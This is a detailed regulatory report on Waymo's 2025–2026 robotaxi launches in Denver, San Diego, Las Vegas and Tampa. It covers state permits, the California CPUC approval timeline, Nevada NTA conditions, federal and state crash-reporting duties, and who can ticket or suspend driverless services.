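Waymo announced its Denver plans on 2 September 2025. It would begin with about a dozen cars and serve the public by the following year, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The cars were on the streets the next day, with Waymo staff driving them manually. Two weeks later, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that staff would stay in the driver's seat only as a backup once the cars had passed certain safety tests, and that employees would be the first to ride without a backup driver.

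The early stages were slow. Three months in, Waymo still had no date for testing the cars in autonomous mode with a driver on board, according to Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025). In March 2026 every car still carried a human safety operator.

On the day of the July announcement, *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reported that driverless rides would begin in Denver "in a matter of weeks". Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp told The Colorado Sun that rides for the public would follow "later this year". Karp was answering a question about Denver, but some reports gave a year-end deadline for all four cities, which may have come from this answer.

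Driverless cars were carrying employees around Denver by 7 August, according to *Driverless Waymos are now cruising around Denver* (2026), local radio station Krystal 93's summary of a television report. By 18 August a couple of dozen cars were on the road, often with nobody inside.

None of these changes required a filing with the state, and Waymo could also decide when the cars were ready for winter. Its January 2026 filing in California excluded driverless operation when there was widespread snow or ice on the road, for both the new Ojai and the older Jaguars. Waymo designed the Ojai for snow, with heated, self-cleaning sensors, and may be willing to run it in worse conditions in Denver. Colorado doesn't require the company to state a limit, so Denver riders can't look one up in a public filing.

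#### The carrier permit

Waymo needed authority from Colorado's PUC before it could charge for rides. No public record appears to show which kind of permit it holds or when the PUC issued it.

The evidence suggests that Waymo had some authority by the time it opened. According to Hoodline, the PUC indicated in March that it would license the company and require insurance once paid service began. Taxi companies had challenged part of Waymo's state permitting by the end of August, so Waymo must have applied for a permit or received one by then. If Axios was right to describe the launch as a service for paying customers, Waymo very probably had its permit by 1 September.

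The taxi companies' complaint of unfair competition would be weaker against a large market taxicab or luxury limousine permit than against an ordinary taxi certificate, which depends on public need.

The permit's missing issue date matters more than its missing category. If the PUC issued the permit before 8 July, Waymo needed nothing more from the state to open in Denver, but if the permit came in late August, the PUC may have delayed the launch.

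Waymo gave internal reasons for the wait. Chris Bonelli, a communications manager at the company, told The Colorado Sun (2026) in mid-August that Waymo was still preparing the depots where it services and charges the cars, and that it had "stringent internal safety and rider quality statistics" to meet before opening to the public. A company has an interest in presenting a delay as caution, but the depot explanation is believable because the cars can't run for long without somewhere to charge.

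#### The State Patrol's "agreement"

The Colorado State Patrol has described Waymo's driving permission more narrowly than the 2017 law does. Its spokesperson, Sherri Mendez, told the Sun that Waymo only had an agreement to operate in the city of Denver. In the same article, Bonelli said that autonomous vehicles were technically already allowed in Colorado and that Waymo would expand its service over time.

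Bonelli's view fits the statute better, because the 2017 act applies statewide and requires the State Patrol's approval only for tests of systems that can't obey traffic law.

Mendez may still have been describing a real understanding between Waymo and the state. The State Patrol helps run the state's task force on automated driving, and in 2025 a transportation official told lawmakers that the task force had identified data privacy, sensor limitations and cybersecurity as challenges that Waymo was handling. State officials had evidently looked at the company's plans, and Waymo may have told them it would start in Denver. Waymo could lose some goodwill by breaking such an understanding, but the 2017 act does not make it binding.

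Waymo's map also fits poorly with any agreement to stay within Denver's boundaries. The service area that Bonelli showed the Sun appeared to include part of Glendale, a separate municipality that Denver surrounds.

### San Diego: Advice Letter 4

Waymo had permission to drive in San Diego for almost nine months before it could sell a driverless ride there. On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved an amendment to the deployment permit it had first issued in September 2021. The approved domain covers freeways, city streets and rural roads, at all speed limits and all hours, in rain and fog.

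Waymo filed the matching request to the CPUC, Advice Letter 4, on 28 January 2026. The commission's approval refers only to "additional portions of Northern and Southern California". Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) lists both San Diego and Sacramento in the DMV-approved territory, so Advice Letter 4 governs San Diego.

The letter also asked for permission to use the Ojai, the vehicle Waymo previously called the Zeekr. Until CPUC staff approved it, Waymo could not use its newest model for paid driverless rides in San Francisco or Los Angeles either.

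#### Two protests and 29 letters of support

San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System and its Taxicab Advisory Committee protested. The transit system feared blocked trolley tracks, demanded local control, and argued that Waymo would harm the taxi industry. The committee asked the commission to deny the request, arguing that taxis already face more local oversight than companies like Uber and that adding robotaxis without local rules would widen the gap and put more drivers out of work.

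There were also 29 responses in favor, from chambers of commerce, cycling groups, disability advocates and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, among others. Many expected fewer crashes or better transportation for people who can't drive.

The CPUC staff rejected both protests as improper. Staff could consider only whether the updated safety plan for the larger area and the new vehicle met the requirements of the commission's 2020 decision. They left taxi competition and local control to the commission's open rulemaking. They also corrected the committee's description of Waymo as a ride-hailing company.

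This reasoning follows the commission's rules, and Waymo made much the same argument in its reply, pointing out that neither protest disputed that its application was complete or that its safety plan was adequate. A protest about the plan itself would have been harder to dismiss. The transit system could have asked, for instance, how Waymo would protect passengers in a car stopped on trolley tracks.

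CPUC staff came close to asking this themselves on 1 May, when they requested more detail on children riding alone and on rider safety during major disruptions. Waymo answered on 15 May. It said it uses age requirements at sign-up, detection inside the car and enforcement of its terms of service to keep children from riding alone. For disruptions, it described its response teams, changes to operations and messages to riders. The public had until 28 May to protest the new material, and nobody did.

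#### Where the nine months went

Protests account for little of the delay. The dates in the commission's approval show who was responsible for each stage.

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November to 28 January | 68 | Waymo had DMV approval but had not yet filed with the CPUC |
| 28 January to 24 February | 27 | Protests, letters of support and Waymo's reply |
| 24 February to 1 May | 66 | Staff review, ending in a request for more information |
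| 1 May to 15 May | 14 | Waymo prepared its answer |
| 15 May to 28 May | 13 | Notice and second protest period |
| 28 May to 14 August | 78 | Staff review, ending in approval |

CPUC staff had the filing for more than half of the 266 days, not counting the two comment periods. Waymo used 82 days, mostly before it filed. If staff had asked their questions in early March, they might have saved nearly two months without reducing scrutiny. The commission did not explain in its approval why the final review took 11 weeks after the second comment period drew no protests.

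On 8 July the filing was in that last stage. Waymo was also in the CPUC's driverless pilot program, and might have been able to offer the public free rides in San Diego if its DMV testing permit covered the city. It waited instead for the permit to charge for rides. The 14 August approval let Waymo begin charging that day.

### Las Vegas: docket 26-06007

It isn't publicly clear whether Waymo held a testing certificate or a certificate of compliance from Nevada's DMV on 8 July, because the state keeps such filings confidential by default. Waymo must have had one or the other if, as the press reported, driverless rides began in Las Vegas that day.

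More public records are available for the passenger permit. On 16 June the Nevada Transportation Authority gave notice of Waymo's application, docket 26-06007. Waymo asked to operate in Clark County, including Harry Reid International and Henderson Executive airports, with no more than 1,000 vehicles in the first 12 months. Anyone with a direct and substantial interest could protest until 16 July.

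The protest period therefore had eight days left when Waymo announced that driverless operation in Las Vegas was coming soon. Employee rides did not depend on the outcome, because Waymo was not selling them.

On 20 August, the NTA's commissioners voted unanimously to approve Waymo, Tesla and Aviari Services. Waymo had waited 65 days from the notice. Zoox waited from January 2025 until July 2026 for permission to charge fares (Gioino, 2026, *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits*). But Zoox was missing paperwork and has an unusual vehicle, so its wait is a poor guide to how long the agency takes with more conventional cars.

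#### The conditions in the order

Waymo could not start selling rides the day after the vote. NTA staff first had to verify that it had met the commissioners' conditions, and only then would the agency issue the permit. The Nevada Transportation Authority listed these requirements for all three companies in its announcement:

- **Vehicles.** The company documents its vehicle inspections, and it keeps inspection, maintenance and repair records.
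- **Insurance.** It maintains the coverage that Nevada requires.
- **Fares and the app.** It submits its rates before offering rides and gives the NTA information about its passenger app for review.
- **Passengers.** It follows the rules on accessibility, nondiscrimination and receipts.
- **Emergencies.** It gives first responders in its service area a contact they can reach 24 hours a day.
- **Reports.** It reports crashes and other events as the law requires.
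- **Starting date.** It begins operating within 120 days after the NTA issues the permit.
- **Airport.** It gets authorization from the Clark County Department of Aviation before serving Harry Reid.
- **Changes.** It operates only within the authority that the NTA has granted, and gets prior approval to change its operational design domain, its geofence (the virtual boundary of its service area) or its operating parameters.

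Much of this list repeats chapter 706B, but the emergency contact is a sensible addition. A day before the vote, Fortune published a complaint from Clark County that robotaxis affect its fire department, its business licensing office and the airport, although the county doesn't authorize them. The contact should help the fire department, and the airport condition gives the county some control over its terminals, but neither gives the county a say in how many robotaxis use the Strip.

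The 120-day deadline is generous, since Waymo would have had until 18 December to begin service even if the NTA had issued the permit on the day of the vote. The deadline's purpose is less clear, because Nevada doesn't limit the number of these permits and an unused one doesn't keep other companies out. It may be meant to prevent a company from starting service on old inspection and insurance papers.

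The condition on changes could affect Waymo more. In Denver, Bonelli described the company's usual method as "land and expand", which means opening in about 50 square miles and extending the area as it gains confidence. Waymo's area in Phoenix had grown to 350 square miles. If the Las Vegas order sets a boundary smaller than Clark County, Waymo has to go back to the NTA each time it wants to expand beyond it, whereas in Denver and Tampa it can change the boundary itself.

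#### 1,000 cars for Waymo and 5,000 for Tesla

Aviari got the same first-year limit as Waymo, 1,000 vehicles, while Tesla got 5,000. Waymo and Tesla each got the number they had requested, so Tesla's higher limit does not necessarily show greater confidence in the company. On Nevada's fee scale, Waymo's request would have cost $60,000 and Tesla's about $300,000.

Only a month earlier, the agency had been much more cautious with Tesla. Besides limiting cars, streets and speed, Tesla's interim permit required "appropriate human supervision" and barred pickups within a quarter mile of the airport without authorization. Each car had to display the word "Robotaxi". If the NTA used the interim permit as a trial, the trial was very short, and ten cars would have produced little evidence about how 5,000 would behave.

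The limit of a thousand cars is unlikely to constrain Waymo soon. That is about a quarter of its national fleet in May 2026, and it opened in Denver with dozens of cars.

### The openings of 1 and 15 September

Waymo began public rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September, bringing its total to 14 cities. At first, only invited riders could use the service. Tens of thousands of people had signed up in each city, and Waymo said it would steadily admit more of them until the service was open to everyone.

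In Denver, the first riders could travel within about 60 square miles, according to The Colorado Sun, up from the 50 Bonelli had mentioned two weeks earlier. They could not take the cars to the airport or onto freeways, according to Westword's *We tried Denver’s new Waymo self-driving taxis*. Waymo planned to add both within months and increase the fleet from dozens of cars to hundreds.

Las Vegas followed on 15 September, 26 days after the NTA vote. If Waymo charged for those rides, NTA staff must have finished checking the conditions within that time.

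### Which approvals held Waymo back

San Diego had the longest approval process, but it is hard to show that this delayed the opening by much. Waymo could have sold rides there from 14 August but waited another 18 days, opening on the same day as in Tampa, where it had needed no approval. If Waymo's cars and staff were no further along in San Diego than in Tampa, the CPUC delayed the opening by a few weeks at most.

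The shared date could also mean that Waymo was ready in Tampa earlier and held the launch back to announce three cities together. In that case, California's timetable would have delayed Florida's service as well. Waymo was still working on its Denver depots and finishing its tests there on 18 August, four days after the California approval. This is some evidence against a deliberate delay, but Waymo may still have been ready sooner in Tampa.

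The permit is a more likely cause of delay in Las Vegas. Waymo opened there two weeks after the other cities, and it still needed NTA staff to sign off on the conditions after the 20 August vote. If the reports of driverless rides on 8 July are right, its cars in Las Vegas were at least as far along as those in Denver. A shortage of vehicles or an unfinished depot could also explain the two-week delay.

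Waymo's filing dates also affected the timing. Waymo gave CPUC staff six and a half months to review San Diego before the opening, but the NTA gave notice of the Las Vegas application only 11 weeks before 1 September. If Waymo had applied in Nevada in January, when it filed in California, and the NTA had taken the same 65 days, the commissioners would have approved the application in early April.

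## What crashes and trips operators must report in each state

Robotaxi companies report crashes to the federal government under the same rules in all four cities, but state rules differ widely. California collects data on individual trips, Nevada collects totals that it keeps confidential, and Florida has no crash or trip report specifically for robotaxis.

### The federal Standing General Order

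Since 2021, NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, has required companies that make or run automated cars to report crashes. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It applies only to the companies it names, so a new company doesn't have to report until NHTSA adds it.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The robotaxi doesn't have to touch anything. If a Waymo brakes suddenly and the driver behind swerves into a parked van, the Waymo is involved in a crash if someone alleges that its braking contributed. If a passenger hurts their neck when the car brakes hard and hits nothing, the order requires no report because there was no impact.

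A company has five calendar days to report a crash with any of these results:

- Someone dies or goes to a hospital for treatment.
- A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car.
- An airbag deploys in any of the vehicles.
- Any of the vehicles needs a tow.

The company must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must report a crash only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. For example, if another driver bumps a stationary Waymo and does $600 of damage, Waymo usually doesn't have to report it.

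NHTSA said in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, that it wanted to filter out such bumps because they rarely give it anything to investigate. It acknowledged that a stationary automated car can still contribute to a crash, which matters especially for robotaxis because cities have complained most about cars that stop where they shouldn't. NHTSA relies on the more serious crashes, consumer complaints and news reports to find these problems.

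Both deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash. A news story, customer complaint or lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified the allegation. If the company later learns something new about a crash it reported under the five-day rule, such as a more severe injury, it must update the report by the 15th of the next month.

#### The 30-second window

The order covers a crash if the driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. In August 2026 The Colorado Sun mistook this window for a reporting deadline, describing it as a requirement "to report crashes within 30 seconds".

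Without this window, a company could leave out a crash because its system had handed control to a human a moment before impact. The window also brings in some crashes that the system probably didn't cause, including the only Denver incident that the Sun found in a year of NHTSA's data. In January 2026 a Waymo employee switched off the automated driving in a construction zone, tried to move the car closer to the curb and hit a parked pickup truck. The car had been traveling at 6 miles per hour.

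#### What NHTSA publishes

NHTSA publishes the reports each month as files that anyone can download, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. They include the company, the vehicle model, the month of the crash, the type of road and what the car hit. NHTSA removes personal information, the exact day and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three other items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. The last two are probably the most useful to an outsider. Without them, a reader may learn that a Waymo hit a parked car in Tampa but not why, or whether Waymo had designed the system for those conditions. The company must mark the words in the narrative it considers confidential, and NHTSA's chief counsel can reject the request.

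Readers also can't calculate a crash rate from the data alone, because companies don't have to report their mileage or fleet size. The Sun counted more than 3,000 reports since 2021, about two-thirds of them linked to Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service. The count is a poor measure of fault, too. According to the Sun, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that in two-thirds of the crashes involving an automated vehicle, that vehicle was neither the striking vehicle nor the main contributor.

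Anyone calculating a crash rate has to find the mileage elsewhere, often from the company. Waymo's published total was 220.6 million driverless miles as of March 2026. That national total is of little use for estimating rates in Denver or Tampa, where the roads and weather are different and the service is new.

#### NHTSA's decision to keep the order

NHTSA received 14 comments on renewing the order in 2026. Most supported renewal but asked for changes, and the agency kept the order as it was. It declined to require reports of near misses, saying these reports would add to the companies' burden. It estimated the existing burden at 19,208 hours a year across all companies.

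The burden of reporting is a weaker objection for robotaxis than for ordinary cars with driver assistance. NHTSA notes that automated driving systems tend to record and transmit a lot of data, while a carmaker may not hear about a crash in a customer's car. A better objection is that near misses are hard to define, so a company with a cautious definition would report more of them than its competitors and look less safe.

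NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation. This would probably make the reporting duties last longer, since the current order has an end date.

### Nevada: confidential totals

Nevada's DMV gets reports of individual crashes only during testing. Section 482A.095 of the state's autonomous vehicle law requires the company responsible for a test to report a crash within 10 business days if it injures someone or causes damage estimated at more than $750. The public can't normally read these reports, because the state keeps testing documents confidential.

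This rule may have covered Waymo's employee rides in Las Vegas in summer 2026, if the company was still testing then.

#### Crash reports to the Nevada Transportation Authority

A company with a passenger permit reports to the NTA. Section 706B.260 of the Nevada Legislature's chapter on network companies requires two reports:

- **Seven months after the permit:** crashes during the company's first six months of operation.
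- **Thirteen months after the permit:** crashes during its first 12 months of operation.

Each report gives the number of crashes and the highest, lowest and average amounts paid for injuries or deaths, with the same three figures for property damage. The section doesn't require crash dates, locations or causes. It requires no reports after the second one, however much the fleet grows.

The legislature wanted these figures mainly to check whether $1.5 million of insurance per crash is enough. They are not very good even for that, because serious injury claims can take years to settle and the most expensive crashes may be missing from the payouts after 13 months. The NTA also couldn't tell from the totals whether a company's cars were running red lights or being hit while stopped at them.

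The deadlines also don't quite fit the periods they cover. The six-month reporting period begins when the company starts operating, but the seven-month deadline runs from the date it receives its permit. A company that waited the full 120 days allowed between permit and launch would have to file its first report after about three months of service. The problem is small for Waymo, which opened less than four weeks after the NTA's vote.

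Like the insurance requirement, the reports cover only the time between an accepted ride request and the end of the ride, so they leave out crashes while a robotaxi waits for a request.

Only NTA employees may see the companies' reports. The NTA must give legislators combined figures by 1 December each year, which are the public's best chance of seeing Nevada's own data. With so few companies in the program, these figures will probably not show how Waymo compares with Tesla or Zoox. Waymo's first report isn't due until spring 2027, so its crashes could first appear in the December 2027 figures.

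#### Trips, revenue and records

By 15 May each year, a permit holder must also report on its business in the previous calendar year. The Nevada Legislature's regulations require it to describe its services and any new products, and to give the number of trips it arranged in Nevada and its revenue category. The top category starts at $16 million, with no upper limit. This report is confidential too.

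The company must keep records of trips, vehicle inspections, complaints and crashes for at least three years. The regulations let the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) inspect or audit these records at any time during office hours, but the statute requires the company to provide them "only as necessary for the Authority to investigate complaints". Waymo could reasonably refuse a general audit of its crash records if nobody had complained, although the NTA can ask for its business accounts without a complaint.

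A company must also notify the NTA if it suspends service for more than 48 consecutive hours in a 180-day period. The notice is due within 48 hours of the start of the suspension. The agency would therefore learn of a three-day shutdown after a software fault much sooner than it would learn of a crash.

The August 2026 order adds little to these duties. The Nevada Transportation Authority's announcement mentions crash reports under section 706B.260 and "other events as required by law", but gives no new deadline or further detail. The 24-hour emergency contact doesn't create a record for later study.

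Applications are more open, so the public can learn more about the service Waymo proposed in Las Vegas than about how the service is going. An application becomes public when a company files it, except for parts the company asks to keep confidential. To make that request, the company must identify the information, explain why it should be confidential and for how long, and file a redacted copy for the public. Waymo made such a request, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's notice.

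### Colorado: a reported 30-day rule

Colorado's PUC plans to require a report within 30 days of any crash that causes bodily injury or more than $5,000 in property damage, according to Hoodline's March 2026 summary of a Denver Post article. The requirement would apply once Waymo began paid service, so it would not cover the employee rides in July and August.

The legal basis for this requirement is unclear. Hoodline didn't cite a rule, and its wording could describe either an existing rule for passenger carriers or a condition the Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC) intended to put in Waymo's permit. The $5,000 threshold isn't in the general definitions of the PUC's carrier rules, so it would have to come from another rule or from the permit. It is safer to treat the 30 days as the PUC's stated plan than as settled law.

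Colorado's 2017 law would probably not prevent a crash-reporting requirement. It bars state agencies from setting a different driving standard for automated systems, but a reporting requirement doesn't regulate how those systems drive.

Whether Waymo must also file an annual report may depend on its permit. The PUC's definitions tie the annual report to "fully regulated" carriers, meaning common and contract carriers. That group excludes large market taxicab services and luxury limousines, the two categories that seem to fit Waymo best. The PUC might still require other records from them.

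Colorado's yearly report to legislators on testing is little help, since companies don't have to supply data for it. The Sun used federal data to find out how many crashes Waymo had had in Denver.

Police are the other source of crash information. Colorado's general traffic law requires a driver to notify them immediately after a crash that causes injury or property damage. But a State Patrol spokesperson, discussing traffic tickets, told the Sun that Colorado law doesn't count companies operating driverless cars as "drivers". If that reading also applies to crash notices, Waymo may have no duty to call. The driver of another car in the crash would still have to, but if a Waymo hit an unoccupied parked car, the police might depend on Waymo to call voluntarily.

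### Florida: ordinary crash law

Florida has no separate crash report for robotaxis, and its autonomous vehicle laws don't require companies to submit trip counts, mileage or an annual safety report to the state.

Florida relies on the police reports it uses for other cars. Section 316.065 of the Florida Statutes requires a driver to immediately notify the police of a crash that injures or kills someone or causes at least $500 of apparent damage. House Bill 311 adapted this rule in 2019 for cars with nobody inside. A fully autonomous car is exempt if its owner, or someone acting for the owner, promptly reports the crash to a law enforcement agency.

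The car is also exempt if it can alert the police itself. Read literally, this exempts a car that can send an alert but doesn't. The legislature presumably expected cars with this ability to use it, and a company would be foolish to risk relying on the literal reading after an injury.

In Florida, an officer who investigates an injury crash must complete a detailed report and send it to the state. For 60 days after filing, only certain people can get the report, such as those involved, their insurers and journalists. After that, the public can generally request it.

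These reports describe a crash in much more detail than Nevada's totals do, because they include where it happened and what the officer thinks each vehicle did. But how complete they are depends on the police response. No one is required to compile the robotaxi crashes, and the state receives no mileage figures to compare them with. Florida's ride-hailing law requires companies to keep individual ride records for at least a year, which could help an investigator after a particular crash, but it doesn't require companies to report those rides regularly.

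### California: collision reports and trip data

California's DMV has long required companies testing autonomous cars to report within 10 days any collision that causes injury, death or property damage, however minor the damage. The DMV posts the reports online, including the company's description of what happened. The public may therefore be able to read a company's account of a testing crash in California even if NHTSA has redacted it.

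This rule applied to testing, not to commercial deployment. It required a company to report even a scraped mirror when its engineers were in the car, but not once the public was paying for rides.

The drafts of the DMV's 2026 regulations also proposed more regular reporting on deployed cars, including system failures, hard braking and cars that become immobilized. These reports would cover many of the stops that cities complain about, which don't appear in crash data if nothing hits the car. The DMV planned to phase in parts of the revised regulations after April, so which duties apply to a crash in the autumn depends on when each one took effect.

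#### Quarterly reports to the CPUC

The CPUC's 2020 deployment decision requires operators to report quarterly on where individual trips begin and end, miles with and without passengers, requests for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, service to poorer communities and vehicle charging. The commission publishes these reports without the confidential information.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) adopted new data requirements for its pilot and deployment programs in November 2024, in Decision 24-11-002. Companies now also report stoppages. A report limited to crashes would have left out the long stops during San Francisco's December 2025 power outage.

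A city can use trip data to see whether robotaxis serve its poorer neighborhoods or spend much of the day driving empty. The data are less useful for responding quickly to a safety problem, because a quarterly report may arrive months after the event.

#### The 2026 proposal on disclosure

Commissioner Baker's September 2026 proposed decision would change what companies disclose about their operating areas more than what they report about crashes. Companies in the driverless pilot and the safety-driver deployment program would have to update their public information within one business day of a DMV-approved change.

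Tesla objected that an operational design domain contains trade secrets. The proposal addresses this fairly well, because it would not make a company publish the technical information behind its map and basic operating limits. All three members of the public who commented asked for more transparency about the services the commission authorizes.

Los Angeles's transportation department, taxi workers and a union also wanted separate data on airport trips, such as the number of pickups and the effect on congestion. Waymo, Zoox, Lyft and Tesla answered that existing reports cover those trips. The proposal would not create a new airport dataset, but staff would publish each airport's written permission. It would also postpone larger policy changes for cars without steering wheels or pedals, because there is little data yet on how these cars affect passengers.

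### The same collision in four cities

Suppose a Waymo with a paying passenger scrapes another car while changing lanes on Monday, 5 October 2026, with its automated driving system engaged. The other driver has a sore wrist but doesn't go to a hospital. The damage comes to $6,000, no airbag deploys, and both cars can drive away. Waymo learns of the crash that day.

In every city, Waymo must report the crash to NHTSA because the damage exceeds $1,000. The report is due on Monday, 16 November, because the usual deadline, 15 November, is a Sunday. The public can find the crash in NHTSA's monthly data, perhaps without the full narrative. If the other driver had gone to a hospital by ambulance that evening, the report would have been due by Saturday, 10 October, because weekends don't extend the five-day deadline.

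**Las Vegas.** The police should hear of the crash promptly, because Nevada's general traffic law requires drivers to report injury crashes. Waymo doesn't have to file a testing report with the DMV for a crash during public service. It includes the crash in its first report to the NTA, which is due between 20 March and 15 April 2027 if the NTA issued the permit between its August vote and Waymo's opening. The crash may appear in a combined public total in December 2027. That total would exclude the crash if the car had been empty and waiting for a request.

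In Denver, the other driver must notify the police immediately. If the PUC's reported requirement is in force, Waymo must also report the crash to the commission by 4 November, because the injury and the damage each meet the threshold. The PUC hasn't announced a public database of these crashes, so the police report is probably the most detailed local account the public can request.

After a crash in Tampa, Waymo or its car alerts the police, and the other driver must notify them too. The investigating officer sends a crash report to the state. Waymo doesn't have to send a separate robotaxi report to any state agency. Most people have to wait 60 days for the police report, and they need to know about the crash to ask for it.

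**San Diego.** California's general traffic law requires a driver to report an injury crash to the police within 24 hours. If the crash happened during testing, Waymo would also have to report it to the DMV by 15 October, and the DMV would post the report online. For a paid ride, the DMV requirement would depend on which of the department's 2026 reporting rules had taken effect. Waymo includes the trip in its quarterly data for the CPUC, which releases a public version.

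| Place | Crash reports | Trip and business reports | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities (federal) | NHTSA, within five days for serious crashes and by the 15th of the next month for most others | None | Monthly data, sometimes without the narrative |
| Las Vegas | DMV within 10 business days during testing; NTA totals 7 and 13 months after the permit | Annual trip count and revenue category | Combined crash figures that the NTA gives legislators |
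| Denver | PUC within 30 days, according to press reports | Annual report for common and contract carriers; unclear for Waymo | Police reports on request |
| Tampa | Police only | No regular report to the state | Police reports, generally after 60 days |
| San Diego | DMV within 10 days during testing; deployment duties depend on the 2026 phase-in | Quarterly trip and service data to the CPUC | DMV collision reports and public versions of the CPUC data |

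## Who can ticket, fine or suspend a robotaxi service, and the changes proposed by December 2026

When a robotaxi runs a red light, police have no driver to ticket, and the state has no driver's license to take away after repeated violations. Only California has set up a procedure for handling these violations. The states also differ in whether any agency can stop a service that drives badly.

| State | Moving violation with nobody on board | Fines on the company | Power to stop the service |
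|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | No ticketing procedure in the autonomous vehicle chapters | DMV up to $2,500; NTA up to $100,000 for a narrow class of violations | NTA, for the same narrow class |
| Colorado | No citation, according to the State Patrol | PUC, as with other carriers | PUC, through the carrier permit |
| Florida | The driving system is the legal operator, with no procedure for ticketing it | None specific to robotaxis | No robotaxi permit to suspend |
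| California | Police notice to the company, without a fine | CPUC | DMV and CPUC |

### Traffic tickets in Colorado, Nevada and Florida

Colorado police can pull over a driverless car but can't cite it, State Patrol spokesperson Sherri Mendez told The Colorado Sun in August 2026. She said this was because state law doesn't count the companies that operate these cars as "drivers". Waymo says it designed its cars to recognize sirens and police lights and pull over, so police should be able to stop them, but the officer then has nobody to ticket. Waymo's cars can still get parking tickets, which are easier to issue because an officer can leave one on an empty car.

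Brent Weisberg, a spokesman for Denver's Department of Public Safety, gave the Sun a different account. He said Denver police handle moving violations and that he could find none issued to Waymo. The cars may have broken no traffic laws in front of an officer, or officers may have believed they couldn't ticket them. If the State Patrol is right about the law, the lack of tickets is weak evidence of how well the cars drive.

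The Denver Post searched county court records in late 2025 and found no speeding or obstruction violations from Waymo's first two months in Denver, according to Government Technology. But Waymo still had staff in the cars then, so police could have ticketed a person.

On 27 August 2026, a man driving on West 8th Avenue in Denver hit the car in front and pushed it into a stopped, empty Waymo. Both human drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason. Waymo said it had yielded to a pedestrian waiting to cross, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. Police cited the man for following too closely and found no sign that the Waymo had caused the crash. Under the State Patrol's reading of the law, they could not have cited anyone for the Waymo's stop even if they had decided it was illegal.

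A spokesperson for Denver's transportation department told Westword that Waymo would be liable if one of its cars caused a crash. That helps someone whose car is damaged, but it doesn't replace a ticket, because most traffic violations harm nobody and so never lead to a claim.

Other readings of the law are possible besides the State Patrol's. The 2017 act keeps laws about the physical driving of a vehicle in force for automated systems, and legislators presumably expected someone to be responsible for violations. But they didn't say which person or company, and an officer is unlikely to test a new legal theory at the roadside.

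Nevada has a similar gap. An empty Waymo must still stop at a red light, but the Nevada Legislature's chapter on autonomous vehicles doesn't specify who gets the ticket if it doesn't. The state's regulations suggest that it would go to the person who engaged the system. If that meant the technician who switched on the car that morning, the ticket would punish someone who had no part in the mistake.

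Florida's statute is clearer about who is driving, because it makes the automated driving system the operator when it is engaged. But software can't pay a fine, so an officer who saw a robotaxi run a red light in Tampa would have to work out whom to name on the citation. This problem doesn't arise for violations that Florida charges to a vehicle's registered owner, such as parking violations and running red lights when caught on camera.

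### California's notices of noncompliance

California police have been able to send robotaxi companies a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" since 1 July 2026. Assembly Bill 1777, by former Assemblymember Philip Ting of San Francisco, created the procedure, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the department wanted to close a gap in how the state handled moving violations, the Miami Herald reported.

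The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. An officer who stops the car may tell the company's remote operator that a notice is coming. The officer leaves it where the company keeps the car's registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene.
2. If the officer saw a violation but didn't stop the car, the police send the notice to the company's address.
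3. The company forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The deadline is 24 hours if the officer asks for priority review because the car's driving seemed to put people in danger.
4. The DMV investigates and decides what the company must fix.

The notice carries no fine. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to a department statement in The Washington Times (2026). The DMV can do the same if the company misses the forwarding deadline.

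A fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to a company of Waymo's size, while losing its permit would. Cars that run the same software may also repeat the same mistake, so the DMV could spot a fault from ten notices about one intersection that a traffic court might miss if it heard ten separate cases. Sending notices instead of fines can still look lenient, because a human driver who made the same illegal turn would have to pay.

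The DMV gets the notice from the company that the officer is accusing, and the DMV's instructions don't require the police to send the department a copy. A company that hid a notice would risk its permit, but the DMV might never find out.

### Nevada: the larger fine does not cover driving

Nevada's DMV can fine a company up to $2,500 for violating chapter 482A, the law on autonomous vehicles, or the department's regulations. Knowingly falsifying a document for the DMV under that chapter is also a gross misdemeanor. The chapter itself gives the department no power to suspend a service.

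It isn't clear that the DMV could use even the $2,500 fine after an ordinary traffic offense. A car that runs a red light breaks the traffic code but not necessarily chapter 482A, which only requires that an empty car be able to reach a minimal risk condition when its system fails. The DMV would have a better case if a car kept driving after its system failed.

The NTA, which licenses robotaxi companies, has much stronger penalties. Under section 706B.280 of the Nevada Legislature's chapter on network companies, it can fine a company up to $100,000 per violation, suspend its permit or revoke it. Before it can do any of these things, it must determine that:

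- the company or its car violated the permit, chapter 706B or the NTA's regulations;
- the violation was willful;
- it endangered public safety "in a manner unrelated to the provisions of chapter 482A".

The last condition excludes most driving faults. If Waymo knew that its cars in Las Vegas were entering closed construction zones and kept carrying passengers, the NTA might well prove that this was willful and dangerous. But Waymo would answer that the danger came from the driving system, which chapter 482A covers, and the NTA would probably lose.

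Section 706B.170 forbids a company to connect a passenger to a car that doesn't comply with chapter 482A. The NTA can't easily enforce this rule, even though it is in the NTA's own chapter, because the danger from a violation would almost by definition be related to chapter 482A.

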